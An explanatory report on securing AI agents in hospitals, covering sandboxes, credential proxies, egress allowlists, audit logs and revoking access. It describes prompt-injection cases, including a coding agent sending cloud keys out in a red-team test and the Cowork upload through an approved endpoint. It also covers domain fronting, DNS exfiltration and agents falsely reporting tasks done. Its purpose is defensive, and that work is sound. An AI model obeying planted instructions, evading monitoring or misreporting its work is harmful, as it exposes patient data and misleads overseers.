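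The agent also mustn't be able to change the sandbox's rules. Many organisations manage containers with Kubernetes, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) includes rules that make Kubernetes refuse an agent's requests to delete running programs or modify the areas that control the agents.

A sandbox does not protect the data inside it. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an agent platform, LLENS, on its closed medical network since 14 September 2026. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox where the model can run code but can't contact the internet or the hospital network, except through interfaces the developers prepared. Each staff member has a separate workspace. Enda and colleagues accept that the model may still follow instructions planted in an attachment. Those instructions could change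 the user's conversation, workspace and any shared folder the user can write to.

An attack could spread through the shared folders, where staff save "recipes", written procedures that the model can follow again for other users. If a planted instruction ended up in a department's recipe, it could affect a colleague's session weeks later. Enda and colleagues tested the platform's accuracy and speed but not its resistance to attacks.

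Isolation can also make attacks harder for the hospital's security staff to detect, because the monitoring software on a computer can't inspect activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

### A proxy that holds the credentials

A sandboxed agent still needs a credential to query the record system, and if the credential is inside the sandbox, a misled model can copy it. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read a file of Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user.

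A credential proxy is a separate program that keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox. A typical request goes through it as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the request with no credential, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The proxy checks the destination, and ideally the operation, against its rules.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real credential and forwards it.
4. The proxy returns the response to the agent.

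The proxy in *Tracekit Box* (2026) adds each secret only to requests for exact destinations, and only in one specified part of the request. It also removes the secret from any response that repeats it.

Keeping the key in the proxy prevents an attacker from stealing it through the agent and using it from another computer, but doesn't prevent misuse of the key through the proxy. If the proxy holds a database administrator's password and forwards every command, a misled model can delete the whole database without receiving the password. The proxy's credential should therefore be as narrow as one the agent would hold itself, such as a token for one patient's chart.

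### An egress allowlist

An egress allowlist, which the network enforces, names the only outside addresses a machine may contact. It stops an agent from sending charts to an unknown website or downloading an attacker's program. It works best together with limits on the agent's file access. InfoQ (2025) reported Anthropic's reasoning that an agent with free network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

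Many allowlists check only the destination name that a program supplies, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. A program can get around this check through domain fronting, in which it gives an approved name but puts a different destination inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this, but it then handles patient data in readable form and needs strong protection of its own.

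The network also has to block direct connections, since some programs ignore the proxy setting. Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default for one of its standard functions.

### Network segments inside the hospital

An egress allowlist controls connections to the outside, but an agent's machine may still be able to reach other machines in the hospital. Segmentation divides the internal network with firewalls, so each part accepts only certain connections from the others. The attack on Ireland's health service spread through a network with few such barriers.

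The discharge assistant needs very few internal connections:

| Destination | Allow a connection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The record system's FHIR server | Yes | The assistant reads the chart and saves its draft there |
| The model's server, or a proxy to an outside model | Yes | The model produces the draft |
| The record system's database | No | The FHIR server queries it on the assistant's behalf |
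| The central directory | No | A separate sign-in server can check the clinician's identity |
| Backups | No | The task never uses them |
| Medical devices | No | Their readings are already in the chart |

These limits also mean that someone who steals a domain administrator's password can do much less damage with it on a machine that cannot contact the directory. But segmentation does not make a permitted connection safe, so an assistant with overly broad scopes could still alter records through the FHIR server.

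*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that University Hospital Bonn built for its own model, with three network zones. An entry zone accepts connections only from the hospital's network. An inner zone runs the chat application and the model, with no route to outside networks. An optional exit zone allows specific connections, such as checking passwords against the central directory, and the firewall restricts each one to a fixed address.

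Automated tests check that the containers can't reach the internet, and the software shuts containers down if a forbidden route opens. These safeguards are needed because a later update could easily undo a firewall rule by accident. During a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, the monitoring detected no breach of the network boundaries. So short a pilot with so few users is weak evidence that the boundaries would stop a determined attacker, but the hospital's information security officer also required a live audit before approving the system.

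### One bad request through the layers

Suppose the discharge assistant's developers have unwisely given it a tool that runs code, and it then reads a referral letter with a hidden instruction to send the patient's notes to an outside website.

1. The model outputs code to read the notes and send them. If the assistant had only its narrow chart tools, the attack would end here, because none of them can contact a website.
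2. The sandbox runs the code. It blocks access to other patients' files, but the assistant needs this patient's notes for its task, so the code can read them.
3. The code tries to send the notes. The attacker's website doesn't require a hospital credential, so withholding credentials doesn't stop the request.
4. The egress filter finds that the address isn't on the allowlist, refuses the connection and logs the attempt.

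The allowlist is therefore the layer that stops data from leaving. The sandbox should also block direct lookups of internet addresses, because an attacker can hide small amounts of data in the name a program looks up. In the locked-down container that Anthropic's guide describes, both lookups and direct connections fail.

An allowlist does not stop a hidden instruction from sending data out through an approved service. This happened with Claude Cowork, whose allowlist has to include Anthropic's own servers. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could supply both hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account, and the egress proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved.

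Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function there, including functions nobody considered. It added a proxy that rejects any request to its servers that doesn't carry the session's own token. A hospital that uses a remote model also has to approve the provider's address, so it needs a similar check.

Even with that check, the agent could use any risky function that the hospital's own account permits, such as publishing a file at a public link, unless the proxy blocks that function. The letter could also lead the model to write a false draft, which requires no forbidden connection.

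### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for healthcare that combines these controls. Maiti is a vice president at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. The paper covers nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents used Claude models and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model a command line. They seem to have worked mainly on software development, operations and security, so the paper offers little evidence about agents that read charts or prepare orders.

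The design has four layers:

| Layer | What it should stop | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A gVisor sandbox | Commands that affect the host or other agents | Damage inside the sandbox |
| A credential proxy beside each agent | Theft of keys | Misuse of keys through the proxy |
| An egress allowlist for each type of agent | Data going to unlisted addresses | Data going to listed ones |
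| Labels that tell the model who sent a message and which text to distrust | Obedience to planted instructions | The model may ignore the labels |

Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer, because they work only if the model follows them.

The paper's best evidence is another agent's audit of the nine machines on 11 March 2026, which produced four high-severity findings on three of them. One machine's startup file contained 12 keys, including ones for GitHub (where programmers store code) and Amazon's cloud. Two configuration files had permissions that let any program on their machines read them, and a third machine had an Amazon key in its startup file. These are ordinary mistakes, and a credential proxy would prevent most of them because the agent's container would hold no keys.

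The company fixed all four on the same day by removing keys from the startup files and correcting the permissions. But the procedure saved backups of the startup files, which may still contain the keys, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. Several medium-severity findings, which also involved credentials in scattered files, remained open. The audit took place two days after the company produced its third and most secure machine image (the template for setting up a machine), so the new image either had not reached these machines or had not prevented the problem.

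Evidence for the four-layer design is much weaker. The abstract describes the architecture as developed and deployed, but the body of the paper calls the full version the "current migration target". The latest machines for which the paper gives a date had the labelling rules but no gVisor sandbox, credential proxy or per-agent allowlist. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March.

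Maiti also compares the design with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and direct protection in nine in the main text, but the paper's table supports direct protection in only eight. Of the other three, one has partial protection, one is outside the design's scope, and one is an example of good behaviour that needs no defence. Protection in two of the eight relies entirely on the labels, and Maiti doesn't report repeating any of the attacks against the finished design.

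The allowlists may also be weaker than they appear, because they let agents that handle operations contact Telegram, a public messaging service. An attacker who supplied their own Telegram key might receive data the same way as in the Cowork incident, unless the proxy rejected that key.

According to Maiti, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reading 20% to 40% slower. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the connection delay is at most 1% of the response time. Maiti gives no method for these measurements, but even a connection delay several times longer would hardly be noticeable. Speed is therefore a poor reason to run an agent without a sandbox if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model.

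### Local and remote models

A hospital can run an open model on its own server or send text to a provider's model over the internet. At Keio University Hospital, Masayoshi and colleagues used a provider's model, GPT-4.1. They connected to it through a proxy inside the hospital and an encrypted link, under a contract that barred the use of their data for training. Patient information still left the hospital, so the hospital had to trust the provider and keep a network route to it open.

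A local model removes that need, and it no longer has to be small. The Hokkaido platform runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on one server with eight graphics processors. The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, 13 points below the best cloud models, but an examination score doesn't measure how reliably an agent stays within its task.

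Where the model runs affects where the text goes, but not what the agent's credentials permit. A local model with a domain administrator's account could reset every password in the hospital without sending anything to the internet, while a remote model whose software holds a read-only token for one patient could not reset any. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review, recommends audit logs and least-privilege access to records wherever the hospital hosts the model.

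At Hokkaido, staff currently export data from the record system and attach it to a conversation, so the agent receives only what a person has selected. Enda and colleagues intend to connect the platform directly to the record database. If that connection uses an account that can query every chart, the agent will have access to far more records, even though the model stays on the same server.

Nowak and colleagues point out that chat histories, prompts and server logs on a locally hosted system also become stores of patient information, which need protection. Bonn's data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days. Malicious code could also arrive in a downloaded model file or in the open-source software used with it.

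Clinical databases contain letters from other hospitals and messages from patients, so Nowak and colleagues go too far when they argue that a local agent "interacting only with internal clinical databases processes trusted data". Bonn's network rules could stop an agent misled by such text from sending data to the internet, but not from writing a false summary.

In some products, the model and the code run on different machines. Red Hat, a software company, describes an arrangement in which the model runs in Anthropic's cloud and the customer's machines run the code and hold the files. A model can't summarise a chart without receiving its text, so that text would still have to go to the cloud, although Red Hat claims that the customer's data stays on the customer's infrastructure. Red Hat points out that the customer still has to isolate the code and protect the credentials, and it promotes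 a product for doing so.

### How a shared tool server can undo the separation

Building one tool server for many agents saves hospitals a lot of work, because they don't have to connect each agent to the record system separately. Masayoshi and colleagues hope to turn the Keio tools into shared infrastructure for the whole hospital.

Suppose a hospital has three agents. The discharge assistant reads one chart and saves drafts, a scheduling agent changes appointments, and an infection control agent reads laboratory results from every ward. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the permissions each should have. If the tool server uses one account for all three, that account needs

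*G = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃*

If the tool server checks only that a request comes from one of the hospital's three agents, each agent gets the combined permissions of all three. An instruction in a referral letter could then lead the discharge assistant to cancel appointments or fetch another ward's results. The network wouldn't block the request, because all three agents are allowed to contact the tool server.

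The agent's sandbox may not help either, because the tool server runs outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system that runs tools in a sandbox when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of its virtual machine, partly because some of them had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer.

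A safer server passes on a separate token for each agent and user, so that the record system can apply the overlap rule to every request. The server also takes the patient's identity from that token instead of from the model's text. If an older database can't accept these tokens, the hospital can run a separate tool server for each agent, each with its own account with limited access. Hokkaido's platform fixes each agent's list of tools on the server, so users can't add to it in a conversation. This limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but a laboratory tool that accepts any patient's number, as Keio's does, would still need a limit on which patients the agent can look up.

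An outside company that runs a tool server can change how a tool behaves after the hospital has approved it. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed tools on fake data first. A hospital can test its own server by using each agent's credentials to call the other agents' tools and confirming that the server rejects the calls.

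## Logging what the model does and withdrawing its access

Some harmful actions will get past a hospital's limits, because an agent can write a false draft or misuse an approved service without breaking any network rule. To find out what the agent did and stop it from doing more, the hospital must have kept adequate logs and know in advance how to withdraw the agent's access.

### What a log has to record

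An ordinary EMR audit log records who used the system, when and from where, and what they viewed, entered, changed or printed. Lawyers can use these logs in malpractice cases, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. To reconstruct an agent's action, an investigator also needs to know who made the request, which agent acted, which patient it concerned, what the tool call contained, what data came back, who approved the result and which model version was running.

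*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Suppose an assistant prepares the wrong dose of potassium, and the log records only that it searched the laboratory results. The assistant may have fetched last month's result, or fetched today's and miscalculated. The hospital would fix these faults in different ways, but the log doesn't show which one occurred.

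The log also needs to include failed attempts. If software refuses an order for 300 milliequivalents and the agent then prepares one for 40, an investigator who sees only the second order will miss the warning sign. Nian and colleagues point out that one missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. If the log has no approval times, nobody can use it to verify that a clinician approved each order before the pharmacy acted on it.

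*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This reasoning may give investigators useful leads, but it is also text generated by the model and may not explain what the model did. In Ghafouri's experiment with planted errors, the record system's responses helped judges much more than the agent's reasoning did.

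### A sample entry

FHIR, which HL7 maintains, has two types of record for logging what a model does. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, an AuditEvent describes something that happened in a system, such as a search. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data reached its current state. Both use the word "agent" for anyone or anything that took part, so a physician is also an "agent" in these records.

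The table shows an invented log entry for a potassium order. Its layout draws on sample records in HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* and in *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, guidance from IHE, an organisation that promotes consistent use of health data standards. The last column shows what a log might contain if it recorded only the clinician's name.

| What an investigator needs | Full entry | Record type | Clinician-only log |
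|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Dr Murphy | AuditEvent | Dr Murphy |
| Agent | Order assistant, client ID 4417 | AuditEvent | Not recorded |
| Patient | Record number 20931 | AuditEvent | Record number 20931 |
| Tool call | Search for latest potassium result, 10:02 | AuditEvent | Viewed results, 10:02 |
| Data returned | Laboratory result 7731, version 2 | AuditEvent | Not recorded |
| Credential | Token ID ending 9C1F | AuditEvent | Not recorded |
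| Output | Pended order 905, version 1 | Provenance | Entered order, 10:03 |
| Model | Name, version and prompt | Provenance | Not recorded |
| Approval | Dr Murphy signed version 1, 10:06 | Provenance | Signed order, 10:06 |

An investigator would conclude from the last column that Dr Murphy looked up the result and typed the order. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, warns that an agent's action can look like normal user access.

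An otherwise sensible design can produce a log that names only the clinician. Fire Arrow's *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, a vendor's guide, recommends passing the clinician's own token through the agent to the FHIR server, so that the model can read only what the clinician may read. The server then logs the access under the clinician's identity. Fire Arrow's *AI agents on FHIR* explains that the hospital has to combine that log with the agent's own record of prompts and answers to reconstruct what the agent retrieved. Token Exchange can avoid this problem because its tokens can name both the clinician and the agent.

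The log should identify the token without storing all of it, because anyone who copied a working token from the log could use it. If a system can't read a token's contents, IHE recommends recording no more than its last 32 characters. IHE's standard log layout leaves out the token's scopes and expiry time, so the hospital has to keep the authorisation server's records to find out what the token allowed.

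HL7's draft guide requires a label on any record that AI has influenced, but makes the Provenance record optional. A hospital that adopted only the label would know that AI had influenced an order, but not which model was involved or whether anyone had reviewed its work. The application that makes a change normally writes the Provenance record, so the record's details are only as reliable as that application. Ordinary software, not the model, should fill in the model's version and the approval.

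One developer uses FHIR Provenance records in two German practices with about ten doctors, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). The doctor approves each item before the software saves it, so one record can cover both the approval and the save. A pended order, however, enters the chart before anyone signs it, so the signature needs its own record. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that there are no established standards for audit trails of AI-generated clinical notes, so hospitals have to specify these details in their contracts.

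### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule's audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires hardware, software or procedural mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that holds or uses electronic patient information (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). A hospital that keeps logs but never examines them does not meet the standard. Another provision requires regular review of records such as audit logs and access reports, according to Chiropractic Economics.

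HHS (2017) describes audit trails as covering the activity of application processes as well as users, so an agent's actions belong in them. But the standard doesn't list the fields a log must contain or mention language models. An entry that names only the clinician is therefore not clearly a violation, although it fits poorly with the separate duty to identify each user uniquely.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

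An agent with root access to the server that holds its log could delete the entries for its own actions, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction. The agent's account of events isn't a safe substitute for the log. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) separates the store of audit records from the agent. The paper is an individual draft for discussion, not an internet standard. In its design, the service that receives a request records what arrived, rather than what the agent reports having sent. In a hospital, the record system, the credential proxy and the tool server could each send their entries to a separate log server as events happen. The accounts they use should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

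The log server also needs its own administrators and its own sign-in. If it relied on the hospital's central directory, a domain administrator could reset the password of someone who manages the logs.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on four levels. The last column adds the main weakness that remains at each.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to the log can alter it unnoticed |
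| 1 | Append-only storage, which refuses to delete or reorder entries | Someone who controls the storage may be able to remove the restriction |
| 2 | Hash-chained entries | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Digitally signed entries | Someone who steals the signing key can forge entries |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the one before:

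*hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

If someone alters a log entry, its hash and all later hashes no longer match unless that person recalculates them. The hospital can detect recalculated hashes if it regularly copies the latest hash to a machine that other people manage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this, but a hospital could use a server at another organisation.

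Checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record need not slow an agent noticeably. In tests by Nian and colleagues, the two steps together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Only two of the approaches they surveyed kept tamper-evident records, so a hospital can't assume that a product does.

A protected log can still be incomplete. HL7 expects both the application and the server to record an event, so a mismatch can reveal a problem. If the server logged 15 chart openings and the assistant's software logged 12, someone should look into the other three. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

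Detailed logs also contain patient information. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest logging a hash of a conversation or a tool's output and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control. An investigator can later use the hash to prove that nobody has changed the content, but still needs the content itself. If the hospital deletes chats after 30 days, as Bonn does, it may be unable to reconstruct an error that staff discover after two months. Plain hashes of short values give little privacy, because someone could hash every plausible potassium result and see which one matches. The hash calculation should therefore include a secret key.

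### Detecting unusual access

An audit log helps investigators after an incident, but stopping an incident in progress requires software that examines log entries as they arrive. The simplest check is a limit on how many charts an agent may open. The discharge assistant described earlier spends ten minutes on each summary, or six an hour, so a limit of ten charts an hour would leave some room for busy periods.

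A limit on speed doesn't catch slow misuse. An agent that opened ten charts an hour around the clock would read 7,200 in 30 days without triggering an alarm. The hospital should also compare the agent's activity with its task. The discharge assistant should open a chart only after a clinician starts a summary for that patient, and it has no reason to search for patients by diagnosis. Repeated denied requests are another useful signal, since a properly working agent should seldom request something outside its permissions.

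Limits designed for people produce many false alarms when applied to agents. A job that prepares overnight summaries for a 30-bed ward might read all 30 charts in three minutes, which is normal for the job but would be suspicious if a physician did it. A limit of ten charts an hour would set off an alarm every night, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A better rule would flag charts of patients who aren't on the ward's list, regardless of how fast the job reads them. That rule would still produce some false alarms, such as when a patient moves to another ward at two in the morning or a newborn's summary needs facts from the mother's chart.

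A hospital can run its rules for a few weeks without acting on the alarms, and count the false ones. It can then decide what each alarm should trigger. An unexpected attempt to change a record might justify stopping the agent at once, while an unusual read might only pause it until someone checks. If software stopped the overnight job after every odd read, the morning staff could have no summaries.

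*Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* recommends linking each access to a purpose, the agent's identity and a responsible person or organisation. It also argues that an agent's access to unrelated records should lead to the same review as unjustified access by staff.

### Withdrawing access in order

When a hospital decides to stop an agent, the order of the steps matters:

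1. **Stop new tool calls.** Staff switch off the agent's access at the tool server or credential proxy. This works immediately, even if its tokens are still valid.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** The authorisation server cancels refresh tokens as well as access tokens, or the agent's software could renew its access.
3. **Disable the account.** For a background job, staff disable its service account and replace its keys. If the agent acts for clinicians, they disable the application's registration instead, because disabling the clinicians' accounts would lock them out of the record system.
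4. **Deal with half-finished work.** Staff use the log to find unsigned drafts, pended orders, appointments and messages. They can cancel unsigned orders, but a clinician should review any signed ones, because the patient may need the drug.
5. **Return to the manual procedure.** Clinicians write the summaries and enter the orders themselves.

The hospital should rehearse withdrawing the agent's access while the agent is working normally. After a year of automatic summaries, new staff may never have written one, and nobody may know who should prepare the morning's list. A rehearsal also shows whether the night staff know how to switch the agent off.

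Kühlewind and Birkholz would log every grant, change, revocation and expiry of permission. Investigators could then work out what an agent had permission to do at any moment, including during the shutdown.

### How long a stopped agent can still act

Disabling an account may not stop an agent immediately. Many access tokens carry a digital signature and an expiry time, which a server can check without contacting the authorisation server. A server that checks nothing else will accept the token until it expires, even if the hospital has disabled the account.

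Suppose an agent receives a token at 10:00 and makes one request every two seconds. At 10:05 the hospital disables the agent's account, so it can't get new tokens. The table shows how long the agent can keep making requests under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Latest possible action | Extra time | Extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token; server checks only signature and expiry | 11:00 | 55 minutes | 1,650 |
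| 5-minute tokens, the latest issued at 10:04 | 10:09 | 4 minutes | 120 |
| 60-minute token; server checks for revocation every minute | 10:06 | 1 minute | 30 |
| Tool server also blocks the agent at 10:05 | 10:05 | None | None |

The last row applies only if all the agent's requests go through the tool server. If an attacker has copied the token and can reach the record system another way, the attacker can use the token until it expires or the record system receives notice that the hospital has revoked it.

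Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but require more renewals. A five-minute token must be renewed 12 times an hour, and if the authorisation server fails, every assistant that relies on such tokens loses access within five minutes. A server could instead check each token with the authorisation server at every request, but IHE notes that such checks often reduce performance. A hospital could reserve them for requests that change a record and accept a short delay in withdrawing read access.

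### Break-glass access

Staff may urgently need information in a patient's restricted chart. Break-glass access lets a clinician open the chart at once by giving a reason, which someone reviews later. HIPAA requires an emergency procedure but doesn't specify who may use it or whether software may.

*45 CFR 164.312 Explained*, a guide from the compliance company Accountable, recommends a stated reason, a second person's approval where feasible, immediate alerts to security staff, a time limit and a later review. It also advises hospitals to practise the procedure.

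The main argument for letting a model use break-glass access is speed. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency department, and only restricted psychiatric notes mention that the patient takes lithium. A model could search those notes while the physician attends to the patient's breathing. The physician may not think to look there. Another argument is that one reason hospitals review emergency access by staff is that staff may be curious about a neighbour or a celebrity, and a model has no such curiosity.

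Break-glass access relies on a person to judge that there is an emergency and to justify that judgement afterwards. A model can write a plausible reason for opening any chart, and it can't be disciplined if the reason is false. If the model could override the restriction itself, someone could get around one of the hospital's strictest limits by planting a sentence in a referral letter that says the patient is in danger and the model must open all restricted notes. A fault could also cause the model to declare hundreds of emergencies before anyone reviewed the first.

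A physician can open the chart and then share it with the agent. The physician gives a reason, and the record system issues the agent a new read-only token for that patient's restricted notes, which might expire after 30 minutes. The agent can then search the notes quickly, and the log names the physician who granted access. A notice that records have been withheld, like the one suggested for discharge summaries, would prompt a physician who might not otherwise think to look.

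The case for letting only clinicians decide whether to open restricted notes in an emergency is stronger, because the delay is usually only the time the physician takes to confirm the emergency. The case for letting an agent open them itself is strongest when no clinician is present, such as when the agent finds signs overnight that a patient is deteriorating. Even then, the patient needs a person to come and treat them, so the agent should alert the clinician on duty, who can decide whether to open the notes.

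### Permissions that grow over time

An agent's permissions tend to grow because people notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one. A discharge assistant may gain access to appointments for a trial, then to messages for another department, and keep both after the work ends.

A hospital can use the log to find permissions that an agent no longer needs. If an assistant has 19 scopes but has used only 11 in the past three months, someone should ask why it still has the other eight. Some may be for rare tasks, such as summarizing newborns' records, so removing every unused scope automatically could cause dangerous omissions. Frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is necessary either, since an agent may regularly read notes that its task doesn't require.

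Each permission should have an end date and a named owner who must justify renewing it. The hospital should also review an agent's permissions whenever it gains a tool, moves to another department or switches to a new version of the model. A new version may use the same permissions differently, so the hospital may also need to update what its monitoring software treats as normal activity.

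## Administrative work for which models are offered elevated rights

Clinical tasks don't require administrative rights, but some hospital IT work does. An agent that resets passwords has to change accounts, and one that installs security updates has to change servers. Because these tasks need elevated rights, a hospital can't refuse the rights as unnecessary.

### The case for elevated rights

A hospital may have only a few engineers for hundreds of systems, and most of them don't work at night. An agent can work at any hour and check many machines at once. If it has to wait for a person to approve each change, the hospital loses much of that speed, which matters more now that attackers also use models.

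A May 2026 white paper from Health-ISAC and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics warned that attackers with models like Anthropic's Mythos could exploit flaws much sooner after finding them, so hospitals would have to install fixes faster (Becker's Hospital Review, *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*). In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a group with suspected links to China had already used agents against Asian technology firms. Shane Fry, the technology chief of RunSafe Security, told Fortune (2026) that organisations were already struggling to keep up with fixes and that AI was putting them further behind.

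Hospitals faced this pressure in November 2026, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged organisations to immediately fix a flaw in Java, a widely used programming language found in some hospital record systems. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without a password. In UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*, John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said that hospital teams were searching their networks, medical devices and internet-facing applications for vulnerable copies. Hospitals also have less freedom than other organisations to stop work for an update. Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist quoted by Hook (2026) in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*, pointed out that a hospital can't switch its system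 off for an hour as a bank might.

These people argue for speed, but none of them asks hospitals to give a model an administrator's account. Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, wants health systems to work with AI laboratories on defence, according to *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital could take part in that work without giving a model control of its servers. Maiti goes further in *Caging the Agents* and argues that an agent that audits other agents "must have elevated privileges to perform its function".

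Whether that is true depends on the job.

### Password resets and other help-desk tickets

Hospitals already use agents for some of this work, according to a survey by Semperis, which sells protection and recovery for identity systems such as Active Directory. For Semperis' *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals in eight countries in early 2026. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that 29% of the healthcare respondents used agents for security-related help-desk tickets, such as password resets and remote access, and another 60% planned to within a year. Only 27% were very confident that they could fully regain control of their identity systems if an agent exposed administrator credentials to an attacker.

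Semperis benefits when customers worry about recovery. Its question also required people who were only fairly confident to answer no, so the 73% who didn't say they were very confident did not necessarily expect to fail. Across all industries, Semperis reports that the share who were very confident ranged from 12% in France to 53% in the United States, which may reflect national habits in answering surveys as well as differences in preparation. The published results don't give the number of healthcare respondents.

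Semperis also didn't ask what rights the agents had. The 29% could include a hospital whose agent only sorts tickets and another whose agent uses a domain administrator's account. The company claims that support agents often have too many permissions and may change security settings or lock out whole teams while handling support requests, but it gives no count of such incidents.

The tickets themselves require much less than a domain administrator's account:

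| Ticket | What the agent needs to do | What it doesn't need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked account | Unlock an ordinary staff account | Change the account's permissions |
| Forgotten password | Start a reset for an ordinary staff account | Reset an administrator's password |
| Remote access | Add an approved employee to one existing group | Create groups or change the remote-access settings |

Active Directory lets a hospital delegate password resets for a chosen set of accounts, so the hospital can exclude every administrator and service account. Even so, anyone who can set a physician's password can sign in as that physician. An impostor who persuades the agent to reset the password gets the physician's access to charts. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even though it has only the right that the ticket requires.

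Software outside the model can reduce this danger by checking the caller's identity and sending the reset link only to a phone number already on file. The model then never sees the password or chooses where the link goes. The hospital also shouldn't let the same agent register a new phone, because an impostor who persuaded it to change both the phone number and the password would need nothing else to get into the account.

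With these checks in place, an ordinary program performs the reset. The model works out what the employee needs and explains the steps, and neither task requires administrative rights.

### Epic's search for security faults

Epic has used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws, to look for weaknesses in its own products. Epic got access through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic shares the model with selected organisations for defensive work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*, Stirling Martin, Epic's chief security officer, told customers in August 2026 that the company had "pointed these advanced AI models at our own code". The code runs to several hundred million lines. Martin said the models could combine unrelated issues into a route of attack that Epic's expert developers had not seen.

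One discovery, reported in PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, was that certain configurations of the MyChart patient portal could let someone view patients' records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. A hospital that relied on that log to detect intruders would have missed them. Martin did not say whether an intruder could also have changed records unnoticed.

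The published accounts suggest that the tests were done on Epic's software, not on live hospital systems. The news site Infobae describes the work as an audit of Epic's own code, and adds that Epic says it has no direct access to patients' data, which the hospitals hold. It is unclear from the accounts whether the models only read code or also attacked a running test copy. The work required permission to read the code, and perhaps full control of a test installation with invented patients, but not an administrator's account at any hospital.

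Another company, AISLE (2026), also started its search from software rather than a hospital's accounts. It announced that its automated analyser had found 38 flaws in OpenEMR, a record system whose code is public. The company calls all 38 critical in its headline, but lists only two with the formal "critical" severity rating in its announcement.

It is unclear how much other work Epic stopped after its discovery. Judy Faulkner, its chief executive, announced a pause at a conference in September. SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* reported that Epic had halted most product development for about six weeks, and Infobae put the number of affected projects in the hundreds. A day after Faulkner's announcement, an Epic spokeswoman said the development schedule had not changed since the company presented it in August. Hook later described a pause in "certain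 new elements" of development. These accounts could be consistent if the August schedule already included the security work. Neither Faulkner nor Epic reported an attack or breach.

A hospital still has to check its own settings, since the MyChart problem depended on configuration. An agent could compare a read-only export of those settings with a list of unsafe combinations. The agent would not need the right to change the settings, but the export should stay private because it could help an attacker.

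Most of the delay occurs after flaws are found. Microsoft had used Mythos to find hundreds of serious bugs in its products, but had yet to fix most of them by mid-May 2026, according to internal documents seen by ProPublica. Martin told hospitals to expect an unusually high number of urgent fixes from Epic. Installing fixes is therefore the better argument for elevated rights, because it does require changing live servers.

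### An agent that audits other agents

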